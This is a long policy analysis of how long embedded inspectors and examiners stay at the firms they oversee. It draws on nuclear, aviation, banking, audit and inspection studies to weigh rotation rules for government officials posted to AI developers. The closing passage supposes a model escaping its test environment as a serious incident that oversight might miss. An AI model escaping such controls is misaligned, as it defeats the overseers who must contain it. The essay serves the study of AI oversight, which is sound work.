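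King assumed that every plant would keep at least two residents. To make full use of them, he proposed giving them a small amount of the work done by specialists in the regional offices, including parts of engineering and emergency-preparedness inspections. Residents will therefore stay longer and do some of the work visitors used to do. This is efficient, but fewer people with no history at the plant will visit it.

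The case for the cuts is that plants have become safer. King reports that emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the yearly rate of the early 2000s. This is fairly convincing evidence, because an inspector's opinion doesn't affect whether a reactor shuts down. He also reports that the more serious inspection findings and performance warnings have been about 70 percent less common since 2015 than in the years before. He attributes much of that drop to improvements at the plants, which is plausible. But findings would also fall if inspectors became easier to satisfy, so the drop is weaker evidence on its own.

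### The supervisor at Southwest Airlines

In aviation, the best-known failure of this kind involved a supervisor. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of dozens of its Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor overseeing Southwest's maintenance let the airline keep flying the planes while it caught up on the checks, when it should have grounded them. Inspectors who worked under him had already raised concerns about how he treated the airline. Two of them told a congressional committee what had happened in April 2008.

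Those inspectors dealt with the same airline as their supervisor and still saw the problem. They had enough access and understanding, but he could stop their findings from having any effect. A tour limit that covered only the inspectors would have moved the people who objected and left the supervisor in place. The NRC's ten-year limit has a similar gap, since it applies to junior and senior residents but not to the regional managers who oversee enforcement.

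In July 2008 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop an FAA principal supervisory inspector from overseeing the same airline for more than five years in a row. The bill did not become law. In 2012 Congress passed a broader aviation act that restricted the jobs inspectors could take with airlines they had overseen, but it left out the five-year limit.

### Inspectors on the slaughter line

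Meat inspection is the most continuous of the three systems. Federal inspectors examine cattle, pigs and sheep before slaughter and their carcasses afterwards, and a plant that sells meat across state lines cannot slaughter animals without these inspectors. Charnock and colleagues cite the law requiring these inspections as one precedent for putting evaluators inside AI developers.

Rotation is also easier in meat plants. Inspectors on a large slaughter line typically move between stations, so that no one examines only heads or only organs all day. In plants that process meat but don't slaughter animals, one inspector often visits several companies on a daily round. The government loses little knowledge through either practice, because a diseased liver looks the same in any plant. It can move inspectors more often when their judgement depends less on knowing a particular company. For now,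 work at an AI developer depends heavily on such knowledge, since each company has its own monitoring software and its own way of deciding when a model is safe to release.

### What carries over to a software company

Some of the NRC's practices would transfer to AI developers with little change. A government could post officials in pairs, send each to another developer for one week a year, and have a manager visit regularly to check the officials' reports against conditions on site. The Southwest case suggests that any tour limit should also apply to that manager.

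The rule about nights and weekends might be even more useful at an AI developer than at a power plant, because AI agents and training runs keep going after the staff go home. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options for embedded evaluators. But an official could find out what happened overnight without being there, as long as the developer had kept the logs and the official could open them.

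Walking around is much less useful at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. At Davis-Besse the evidence was a crust on a piece of metal, visible to anyone standing near it. At a developer the equivalent might be a monitoring system that has stopped flagging something, and an official could walk past the engineers' desks every day without finding out. The nuclear industry's lobby group describes NRC residents as having "unfettered access to the plant". The equivalent at a software company is an account with permission to read the relevant systems. An official with a desk but no such account would learn mainly what people chose to say, though those conversations are still useful, especially for finding out which problems worry the staff.

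Inspectors can also check the past state of software more easily than that of a physical plant. Once workers have scraped the deposits off a reactor lid, the next inspector can't see how thick they were. A new official at an AI developer could read the code as it was a year ago and go through old transcripts, if the developer had kept them. A government could therefore lose less when an experienced official leaves if it required developers to keep these records for longer than a tour.

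The reason for the NRC's ten-year limit mostly doesn't apply to AI developers. The agency lengthened tours because people did not want to uproot their families, but OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's are less than an hour's drive away. A government that copied the ten-year limit would accept the risk of capture that comes with a long stay, even though its officials could rotate among these companies without moving house.

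## What happened when examiners were stationed in large banks?

An official's work at an AI developer would be more like examining a large bank than inspecting a reactor. The evidence is mostly in documents, databases and meetings, and several of the biggest firms have offices in the same city. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that oversees national banks, keeps examiners inside the largest ones and moves the head of each team to a different bank every five years. Most examiners below that level have had no such limit.

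Examiners' long stays at banks explain less of the best-known failures in bank supervision than one might expect. In several of these failures, someone at the regulator had noticed a problem, but nobody made the bank fix it in time.

### How the teams work

In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, which held 86 percent of national banking assets, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). That is an average of 36 examiners per bank, compared with two or three resident inspectors at a nuclear site. An examiner-in-charge runs each team, with team leads who each cover one kind of risk, such as lending or consumer protection. Specialists called lead experts work across several banks. Some teams work in OCC offices and others at the bank.

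The law requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months. The OCC spreads this over the year as a series of smaller examinations, each covering one product, function or risk. Between these, examiners meet managers and look for new problems. When they find a significant fault, they send the bank's board and senior managers a written notice called a Matter Requiring Attention. For the worst problems, the OCC can issue a public order or put the bank into receivership.

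The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies that own the banks, so a large bank deals with both agencies. In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest firms. By 2017, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), it had dedicated teams for 13 firms and other teams for horizontal reviews, such as an annual check on whether the large firms held enough capital. The dedicated team recommends a firm's rating, but a committee of senior Fed officials must approve it. This stops an examiner who has grown too fond of a bank from protecting its rating alone, but it also means that an examiner who finds a serious problem must persuade people who have never worked at the bank before the rating can be lowered.

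British supervisors tend not to station staff permanently in banks and do most of their work from their own offices. They can do this because nearly everything a bank examiner needs is in a file or on a screen. Working from headquarters cuts down on shared lunches and corridor conversations, but it doesn't limit tenure, so a supervisor could still deal with the same managers for a decade.

### An attempt to move examiners out

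In 2013 the Comptroller of the Currency invited supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose large banks had come through the financial crisis well, to review the OCC's work. In their report, *An International Review of OCC's Supervision of Large and Midsize Institutions* (OCC, 2013), they praised the examiners' knowledge but were uneasy that some examiners below the top level had spent many years at the same bank.

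The reviewers wrote that examiners who spend years at only one bank "may get stale" and become too familiar with its middle managers. They added that these examiners have little to compare the bank with, and may assume that its controls are adequate. Even examiners who are completely independent of the bank could make this mistake.

Working inside a bank probably made resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) more likely to lose their objectivity. They found it easy to talk to the bank, but they talked less to OCC examiners at other banks. The reviewers, whose own agencies already rotated all supervisory staff, recommended that the OCC move most resident examiners to shared OCC offices and rotate all examination staff. They also wanted the OCC to stagger the moves of senior examiners so that the team at a bank would not lose all their knowledge at once.

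The banks told the reviewers that changing the examiner-in-charge could be disruptive, but that they saw value in rotation. They also wanted to hear more about how other banks managed risk. AI developers might feel similarly about an official who arrived from a competitor, but that could change once they considered what information the official would take to the next posting.

The reviewers spent nine days on site and did not analyse any area in depth. Their warning about stale examiners is the judgement of experienced supervisors, and they did not count how many problems the long-serving examiners had missed.

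In its reply, the OCC (2014) promised to move large-bank examiners to another large bank every five years in cities with more than one large bank. This condition would have spared examiners from moving house, which had made rotation unpopular at the NRC. The OCC also planned to expand its group of lead experts and risk specialists from 21 to 100, partly with staff who worked at banks. It would reduce the number of residents over time but keep some. Those who stayed would keep "unrestricted, real-time access" to the banks' information systems and could speak to managers face to face. About 130 of the OCC's 580 large-bank examiners then worked in shared OCC offices, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*.

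Reviewers from the same three countries returned in November 2016, and the OCC (2016) published their findings as *Analysis of Implementation of 2013 OCC Bank Supervision Peer Review Project*. Most examiners assigned to a single large bank still worked on its premises. More of the OCC's large-bank staff worked in the agency's own offices than before, but mainly because the group of lead experts had grown. The new rotation policy applied only to certain staff outside the union's bargaining unit and let them change jobs without changing banks. The reviewers rated both reforms "partially implemented".

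In 2017 the OCC abandoned its plan to move resident examiners off site, which the Comptroller said was not practical. The agency had begun the plan partly to reduce the perception of capture, but GAO found that the OCC's risk managers had not formally analysed the decision to reverse it.

### A five-year rule with gaps

The rotation rules that GAO describes were much looser than the promise of 2014.

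| Position | Rotation rule | Can the person stay at the same bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner-in-charge | Different bank every five years | No |
| Team lead | Different position every ten years | Yes |
| Other large-bank examiners | None | Yes |
| Deputy comptroller, responsible for several banks | None | Yes |

A team lead could oversee a bank's lending for ten years and then its asset management for another ten. The managers subject to rotation made up 23.2 percent of the large-bank staff in August 2018. A union agreement covered the rest, and the OCC had not decided when it might extend the policy to them. The deputy comptrollers had no limit, but this mattered less because they had served for about three and a half years on average. Unlike the NRC's tour limit, which leaves out managers, the OCC's rules left out most of the day-to-day examiners.

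Every quarter, the OCC's risk office checked a database of staff assignments to see whether managers had rotated on schedule. But a team lead in his or her twentieth year at one bank could count as fully compliant, so the compliance score would be a poor measure of how familiar examiners had become with the people they oversaw.

The OCC also used compliance with the rotation rules to assess its risk of capture, and the only other thing it measured was the tone of its press coverage. Reporters can't see most of what an examiner lets pass, so a lenient regulator could get friendly coverage for years before a bank got into trouble. A government that posts officials to AI developers would do better to measure how long each official has dealt with a company in any role.

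GAO treats rotation mainly as a way to make capture less valuable. A bank gains little by winning over an examiner who will soon leave, or whose decisions several other people check. This argument favours rotating the most powerful officials first, because they make the decisions that a bank most wants to influence. The separate argument about fresh eyes applies equally to a junior examiner who reads the same risk report every month.

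### Decisions without a record

An examiner's decisions are hard to check if the file contains only the final version. GAO found that the OCC did not require examination teams to record the internal discussions or the conversations with banks that contributed to important decisions. The OCC also required teams to delete drafts of key documents.

Suppose an examiner drafts a Matter Requiring Attention, the bank's managers object at a meeting, and the final letter contains only an informal recommendation, which the bank doesn't have to follow. Some bankers have a personal reason to push for this change because they earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings. An auditor who opens the file two years later will find only the recommendation and can't tell whether the managers had a good argument or the examiner gave in. A successor who arrives under a rotation rule has the same problem, and can't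 reopen a concern without knowing it existed.

GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five, and took no position on the other three, though it described steps that would largely meet two of them. It argued that recording deliberations would take time away from examining banks, and that several people already reviewed each important decision. Recording does take time, but the Federal Reserve was already recording its internal meetings to vet examination findings, including any disagreement. The OCC seems to have since moved toward keeping such records. GAO later found that the OCC's procedures for taking a concern further included documenting differences of opinion between examiners and their supervisors, and that the OCC generally followed them.

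GAO's companion report on the Fed describes some good safeguards. For example, staff at the regional Reserve Banks, which do the daily supervision, could take their views directly to officials at the Board in Washington. But GAO also found weak guidance and monitoring, so the four Reserve Banks that oversaw the largest firms might have applied the policies differently. The Fed did not systematically collect data on where its examiners had worked before or where they went afterwards, and it had only begun to build an agency-wide system for managing risks such as capture. It neither accepted nor rejected GAO's six recommendations, but pointed to work it had under way.

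### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversaw nine of the 13 firms in the Fed's programme in 2017. In 2009 it had commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what the financial crisis had shown about its supervision. Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from a weak form of capture. According to GAO's summary of his testimony, it had not strictly enforced its requirements because it deferred to the firms it supervised.

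Long postings may have encouraged this deference, but Beim described it as a habit shared across the New York Fed. Rotation does little to change such a habit, because the replacement examiner comes from the same institution and reports to the same boss. After Beim's report, the New York Fed reorganised its supervision group, partly to promote unbiased analysis. This was a more direct response than changing how long each examiner stayed.

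The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in late 2011, stationed her at Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her after about seven months. She had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors had pressed her to change this finding. She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014. In one conversation, after a meeting about a transaction that had troubled the examiners, a colleague worries that pressing Goldman too hard might discourage it from telling them about such deals in future.

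That worry may be reasonable. Examiners depend on banks to volunteer information, and one who makes every disclosure unpleasant may hear about fewer deals. But examiners who protect their access by never using what they learn have no influence. Examiners can also become reluctant to spoil a useful relationship well before they have spent five years at a firm.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra for poor performance. A judge later dismissed her lawsuit over her findings on Goldman (American Banker, *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*). The ruling depended on the scope of a whistleblower law, so it did not settle who was right about Goldman's policy. The recordings come from one side of the dispute and cover only a few months. They are decent evidence that some examiners were deferential, but weak evidence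 of how common this was. Either Segarra saw a fault that more senior people refused to pursue, or she did not yet know enough to judge what she saw, and in neither case was long tenure her problem.

An examiner in this position needs to be able to take the disagreement to someone other than the manager. At the OCC, examiners can appeal to an ombudsman outside their chain of command, who may open an independent investigation. The rules forbid retaliation, according to GAO, but the appeals are not anonymous because investigators need all the facts. An examiner who hopes to be promoted by that manager might reasonably keep quiet.

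### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives traded by the London staff of its Chief Investment Office. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The OCC had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank at the time.

In March 2013, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses. It found that JPMorgan had left information about the Chief Investment Office out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not noticed. Other reports that reached the examiners showed that the office had broken its own risk limits, but nobody followed up. After newspapers described the trades in April 2012, the OCC asked the bank to explain and accepted its assurances. JPMorgan disclosed large losses the following month.

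The examiners seem to have accepted those assurances out of deference. The missing reports are harder to blame on long tenure, because experience at a bank should help an examiner notice that a familiar report has shrunk. With 65 people on site, probably nobody was responsible for checking that everything had arrived. A government that posted only two officials to an AI developer would have less of this problem, but those officials could easily have too much to read.

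Turnover contributed to the failure at the New York Fed. Its staff had identified risks in the Chief Investment Office some years earlier and recommended examinations that never took place, according to a 2014 evaluation by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. In 2011, the New York Fed reorganised its supervision to make its examiners more independent, and the team lost much of what it knew about the office, including some of the knowledge it needed a year later.

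### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review.

The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. This growth moved it from the Fed's programme for regional banks to a stricter one for large banks, and the supervisory team changed as well. The new team had to learn about the bank while it was still changing, and did not issue its first ratings under the stricter programme until August 2022. The same problem could arise at an AI developer, because a government is most likely to send new people when a company outgrows its old rules, which is also when it most needs people who already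 know the company.

The handover explains only part of what went wrong, because the earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory while several of its weaknesses were developing. The new team found serious faults in how the bank managed its risks and its supply of ready cash. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Keeping the old team might have saved some months, but it could also have preserved that team's favourable view of the bank.

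Barr's review put much of the blame on how supervisors handled problems they had already identified. They did not do enough to make the bank fix its faults quickly, and they spent a long time gathering evidence and building agreement before taking stronger action. They were still preparing an enforcement action when the bank failed. This delay was a failure of escalation, the step from telling a firm about a problem to forcing it to act.

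GAO had pointed out this weakness in 2019. The Fed had no specific, measurable guidelines for escalating a concern and relied on the judgement of examiners and their managers, which could produce inconsistent results. Some discretion is useful because banks and their faults vary widely, but a rule such as "escalate if the bank has not fixed this within six months" would help a new examiner, who could apply it without spending years learning how long the previous examiner waited before escalating.

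The OCC also had trouble with escalation. Its follow-up report said the number of unresolved Matters Requiring Attention at large banks had been rising since 2005. The first group of reviewers had also heard that some examiners hesitated to lower a bank's rating from 2 to 3, on a scale where 1 is best, because the downgrade triggered automatic legal restrictions they considered too harsh for the case. The OCC's reviewers wanted examiners to give the honest rating anyway, and preferred the flexible penalties used in their own countries. The two agencies had different problems. Too little structure lets supervisors put off a decision, while overly rigid consequences can make them avoid the judgement that triggers them.

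### Later changes

The debate over rotation has since turned to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks. The FDIC rotates its examiners-in-charge but did not require rotation for the case managers who follow large banks. GAO concluded that rotating the case managers could limit close relationships with bank management. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* quotes a 2024 GAO report in which several FDIC examiners said that managers had overridden their assessment of a bank without consulting the team or giving adequate support. Rotating only the examiners would therefore leave in place the managers who can overrule them, the same gap as at Southwest Airlines.

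In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board would shrink its supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners who deal with the largest firms, so the cuts fall mainly on the Board staff in Washington who oversee those examiners. If the Reserve Bank teams stay much as they are, each will have fewer outsiders who might question its view of a bank.

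The Fed also told its examiners in November 2025 to concentrate on material risks to a bank's finances and spend less effort on its procedures and documentation. Examiners do waste time on trivial paperwork, and at Silicon Valley Bank a long list of findings did not get the most dangerous problem fixed. But the first sign of trouble in the London Whale case was missing paperwork. The bank had stopped sending the OCC some of its figures, and an examiner who knew what those reports normally contained could have asked about the gap.

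## Do inspectors who know a firm well report fewer faults?

Inspectors tend to report fewer faults at a place they have inspected before, but the difference is fairly small. Factory auditors reported about 4 percent fewer faults when someone on the team had been there before. In Florida, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18 percent more faults than a colleague had on a second visit. More worryingly, a study of American medical device plants found that product recalls became more likely after repeated visits by the same investigator.

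The studies behind these figures cover thousands of inspections, so they show what usually happens better than Davis-Besse or Silicon Valley Bank, which people examined because something had gone badly wrong. But the studies are about visits and yearly audits, not postings. An inspector on a third visit to a factory may have spent less time there than an official posted to an AI developer would in the first month.

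### Why a shorter list can be good news

Suppose an inspector finds ten faults at a factory on her first visit and six on her second. She may have become lenient, or her first visit may have led the factory to repair four of the faults.

She may also have spent her time differently. If she checked the fire exits thoroughly last year and found them sound, she might sensibly look at the wage records this year instead, and so miss a minor new fault at the exits. Her report would look the same as one from an inspector who saw the fault and let it pass.

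Managers rarely assign inspectors to factories at random, which can also make comparisons misleading. If inspectors get to keep the factories that give them no trouble, familiar inspectors will report fewer faults because they visit better factories.

Some of the extra faults that a new inspector reports may be trivial. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites older research which found that new government inspectors tend to nit-pick. They know too little about the industry to judge which violations are risky, so they follow the rulebook and report all of them.

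### New inspectors in Florida restaurants

In Florida, a restaurant often gets the same hygiene inspector several times and then a different one. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compares the violations a new inspector reported with those the previous inspector had reported on his or her second visit. Even after adjusting for how strict each inspector usually is, it finds that the new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors are more attentive on a first visit than on later ones.

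Repairs cannot easily explain this result. If restaurants had been fixing their faults, even a new inspector should have found fewer. Instead, reported faults rose when the inspector changed, which suggests that some were already there when the previous inspector came back.

The main weakness is that this was not an experiment. If managers tended to send a new inspector to restaurants that were getting worse, some of the extra violations would reflect real deterioration. The count also doesn't show how many of the extra violations could have made a customer ill.

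An earlier paper by Jin and Lee, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013), studied a simpler way to get inspectors to notice more. Florida gave inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 potential violations. Using records from July 2003 to June 2009, the paper found that inspectors with the device detected 11 percent more violations. That is not far below the gain from sending a new inspector, although the two studies made different comparisons. If inspectors miss violations on later visits because they pay less attention, a good checklist might help them catch some of those violations without anyone being rotated.

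### Auditors in factories around the world

Many large companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The auditors look for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked emergency exits. Short and her co-authors obtained records from one of the largest auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

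The study compared each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories could not distort the result. When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4 percent fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of 6.5 in an average audit.

Auditors also found fewer violations with each successive audit of a factory, whether or not they had been there before. They found almost one fewer in the second audit than in the first, 2.2 fewer in the third, and 2.8 fewer in the fourth. The drop by the fourth audit was about nine times as large as the effect of a returning auditor. An analyst who ignored the order of the audits could easily have attributed the decline to familiarity, though most of it happened with new auditors too. Some of the decline probably came from real improvements, but factories may also have learned what auditors look for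 and how to hide it.

The way auditors were assigned is less likely to have skewed the results here than in most studies, because managers at the auditing company told the researchers that they chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. The researchers still could not rule out unmeasured differences between the audits. They also could not identify why returning auditors reported less, since friendship with the audited firm's managers and a habit of looking only where problems had turned up before would produce the same result.

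The familiarity effect looks modest next to some others in the same data:

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported, from an average of about 6.5 |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |

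Auditors who had taken two more training courses reported more violations, by about as many as a returning auditor seemed to miss. Who paid for the audit mattered twice as much as whether the auditor had been there before. This is a reason to worry at least as much about evaluators paid by the AI developer they evaluate (as Accenture will be at Anthropic) as about officials who stay too long on a government salary.

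Experience in the job had the opposite effect to experience of the factory. Teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had more years at the auditing company, although each extra year added less. Interviews for the study suggest this is partly because experienced auditors know tricks such as how to detect child labour when the children are absent that day. A regulator can try to keep experience in the job while limiting familiarity with any one firm, by moving inspectors between firms and giving them good reasons to stay in the profession.

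That may be harder in government. Short and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more experienced government inspectors were less strict, and one by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) that linked familiarity between inspectors and firms to milder penalties. Setting a penalty usually involves more discretion than recording whether an exit is blocked, so a friendly relationship can influence it more.

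Few of the auditing managers interviewed worried about sending the same auditor back to a factory. Several liked doing so because an auditor who knew the factory and its staff could finish sooner, which made the audit cheaper. A government short of officials would also be tempted to send the same people back.

### Repeat visits and product recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to plants that make medical devices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) matched 4,767 of these inspections between 2000 and 2006 with 2,863 later recalls of the plants' products.

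George Ball told Today's Medical Developments that fewer violations might mean a better plant, but that recalls are "hard to manipulate". If investigators who knew a plant reported fewer violations because it had improved, its recalls should have fallen.

*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal publisher INFORMS, reports that the risk of a future recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second inspection of a plant and 57 percent higher after the third. The 57 percent figure is less certain because the data contain only 171 third inspections, compared with 1,285 second inspections.

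A first-time investigator's verdict was a good guide to whether the plant would have a recall, but a returning investigator's was a much poorer one, Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). This helps show whether familiar inspectors are lenient or only skip areas they know to be sound, because a clean report from them should have remained a good sign if they were skipping only sound areas.

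It also counts against a more favorable explanation of the extra recalls, which is that investigators who knew a plant well uncovered hidden defects and the company then recalled the products. If that were true, their verdicts should have become more informative with each visit.

Investigators who already knew a plant did not clearly give it fewer of the FDA's most serious verdicts, which lead to official action. The estimate in the study's appendix is close to zero but imprecise enough to allow for a moderate difference in either direction. A regulator that counted only severe verdicts might therefore have seen nothing wrong. Co-author Enno Siemsen suggests that managers relax their standards when they know the investigator, which could happen even if the investigator remained just as strict.

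The study tested whether the FDA had sent repeat investigators to plants that were already in trouble. Neither recent recalls nor the previous verdict predicted how often the same person came back. Plants with the highest-risk devices did get more repeat visits, so the study adjusted for the type of device. The result also held when the study compared each investigator's own inspections with one another, which suggests that it did not come from a few careless people who happened to make many return visits. These are good checks, but they can't rule out every difference that the FDA's managers knew about and the data didn't record.

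Recalls are also an imperfect measure because companies start most of them voluntarily. A conscientious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

The most useful finding for a tenure rule is that the extra recall risk came from consecutive inspections of a plant by the same investigator, which made up 73 percent of repeat inspections. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the returning investigator's visit was associated with a roughly 40 percent lower recall risk, according to the estimates in the appendix. Only 423 inspections were of this type, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. Still, it suggests that familiarity does most harm when nobody else inspects the plant, and that an investigator who returns after a colleague may bring useful knowledge without the complacency.

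The paper estimates that the FDA could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent, by never sending the same investigator twice, or never twice in a row. The extra travel would cost $800,000 a year, or $8,000 for each recall avoided. This would be very cheap, but the estimate assumes that familiarity causes the recalls.

### Compulsory rotation of company auditors

Company audit is the field in which governments have the most experience of forced rotation. An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts are accurate, and a senior member of the audit firm, called the lead partner, is responsible for the work. The company pays the audit firm and usually keeps it for many years, so both have reasons to avoid an argument.

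The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, limits the lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit to five consecutive years with a listed company. Both must then stay away from that company for five years. The company can keep the same audit firm for as long as it wants.

Since 2016, the European Union has also limited how long an audit firm can keep the same client. Listed companies, banks and insurers must normally change their audit firm after ten years. A member state may allow up to 20 years if the company invites other firms to compete for the work, or 24 if it appoints more than one firm to audit it jointly. The firm must then wait four years before returning. Lead partners must step aside after seven years, or sooner if the member state requires it, and wait three years before returning.

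A new lead partner inherits the same files and a team that knows the company, whereas nearly everyone starts again when the audit firm changes. Moving one official out of an AI developer is like changing the partner, while handing the job to another government agency would be like changing the firm. Short and colleagues mention a similar rule in environmental regulation, where every six years California makes companies change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions.

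Compulsory rotation also helps researchers, because the law sets the date of the change regardless of how the audit is going. A company that is free to change its auditor may do so because of a quarrel over the accounts, which makes it hard to tell whether the change or the quarrel affected the next audit.

### Does changing the partner help?

In China, researchers could see how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts before publication. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* found that these corrections were significantly more frequent in the new partner's first year, and also more frequent in the departing partner's last year.

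Seeing the files for the first time could explain the new partner's corrections, but not the departing partner's. The paper describes rotation partly as a form of peer review. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to settle questionable items first, so on this account the work improves even before the rotation takes place.

ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports that the researchers found no evidence that companies reversed the departing partner's final corrections the following year. Reversals would be expected if each new partner made the company change its accounts to suit a personal taste. The finding makes it more likely that the corrections dealt with real errors, though it doesn't prove it.

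The American evidence is less encouraging for rotation. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data from the US audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality fell on average the longer a partner stayed with a company, and little sign that a new partner's fresh perspective improved it. According to the trade site CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and included 2,385 mandatory partner changes.

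This doesn't show that long tenure is harmless. The five-year limit was already in force, so the data can show only whether partners got worse within five years, not how they would behave after ten or fifteen years with the same client. Every partner in the sample also knew that a successor was coming.

Gipper and colleagues also found signs of "shadowing", in which the next lead partner gets involved before the current one leaves. After a compulsory change of partner, audit hours rose and fees fell, so the audit firms seem to have paid for some of the new partner's learning. An official who arrived at an AI developer without similar support might do worse than the American partners did.

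Unexpected changes appear to do more harm. An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), reported that switches of audit firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than compulsory partner changes and more likely to affect quality. Both are also more likely to happen when something is wrong, so the change itself may not cause all of the harm.

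The same doubt applies to the main evidence against changing audit firms. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a company, and found no evidence that fraud became more likely after many years. A new firm may well miss a fraud because it doesn't yet know what the company's normal figures look like. But a company committing fraud also has a reason to replace an auditor who is close to discovering it, and this would put more frauds into the early years even if new auditors were just as good at detecting them.

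Companies can also weaken a rotation rule by waiting for the old partner to come back. In China, partners are allowed to return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that they were more likely to do so where the auditors had made larger corrections just before the two years ended. Companies may have wanted someone more agreeable, or audit firms may have sent an experienced partner to a difficult client. Either way, when the gap is short, a strict replacement can soon be replaced by the former partner.

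### How far each study rules out other explanations

The studies differ mostly in how well they deal with repairs and assignments.

| Study | What it measured | Could the firm's own improvement explain the result? | Could the choice of inspector explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Lee, restaurants | Violations reported | Unlikely, because reports rose when the inspector changed | Possibly, if worsening restaurants got new inspectors |
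| Short and colleagues, factories | Violations reported | Only partly, because the study allowed for the general fall over successive audits | Probably not, judging by how managers assigned auditors |
| Ball and colleagues, device plants | Later recalls | No, because improvement should have reduced recalls | Less likely after several checks, but still possible |
| Lennox and colleagues, Chinese audits | Corrections to draft accounts | Unlikely, because corrections rose around the change | Unlikely, because the law set the date |
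| Carcello and Nagy, American audits | Fraudulent accounts | No, because fraud is not an improvement | Quite possibly, because companies choose when to change firms |

None of the studies that count violations can distinguish an inspector who ignores faults from one who sensibly checks something else. Only the recall study offers evidence on this, and it suggests that the investigator, the plant or both really do become less vigilant.

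These results are also hard to convert into a tenure limit in years. The restaurant effect had appeared by the second visit, as had the rise in recall risk. The American auditors showed no decline over several years, but they worked in teams and had a fixed limit on their tenure, after which a successor would take over. The conditions of the work seem to matter at least as much as the length of tenure.

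### Without a checklist

Nobody has a standard list of violations for a frontier AI developer. An official may object that a monitoring system misses certain actions, that a test is too easy, or that managers ignored a warning, but these objections don't add up to a meaningful total. If an official raises eight objections one year and five the next, headquarters has no average to compare them with.

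Even with a list, a government would have too few officials for statistics to help. Short and colleagues had almost 17,000 audits to detect a difference of 4 percent. Two officials at each of five developers might produce a few dozen substantial reports a year. After a decade, the government could still not know whether its longer-serving officials had become easier to satisfy.

Headquarters could learn more about whether familiarity affects reporting by giving two officials the same safety report and sample of agent transcripts. One official would have spent years at the developer and the other would be new to it. Without talking to each other, they would each write down everything that needed an explanation. Because the records would be identical, the developer could not have repaired anything between the two readings. Headquarters could also choose the readers by lot. Software records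 make this comparison fairly easy, whereas a restaurant inspector cannot repeat a colleague's visit under the same conditions.

Comparing the two lists would still take judgement. If only the newcomer had questioned something, the veteran would have to justify it with evidence. Anything important that only the veteran had noticed would be a reason to keep someone with a long memory of the firm. Headquarters would learn more about a particular official from a few days of this each year than from counting objections.

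Serious incidents are the nearest equivalent to product recalls. If a model escaped its test environment, the government could check whether the posted official had examined the relevant controls and what the official had written about them. But such incidents are too rare to measure an official's performance reliably, and the developer will often know about them first. Where the law doesn't require disclosure, an official who relied on the developer's account might never hear of the most important cases.

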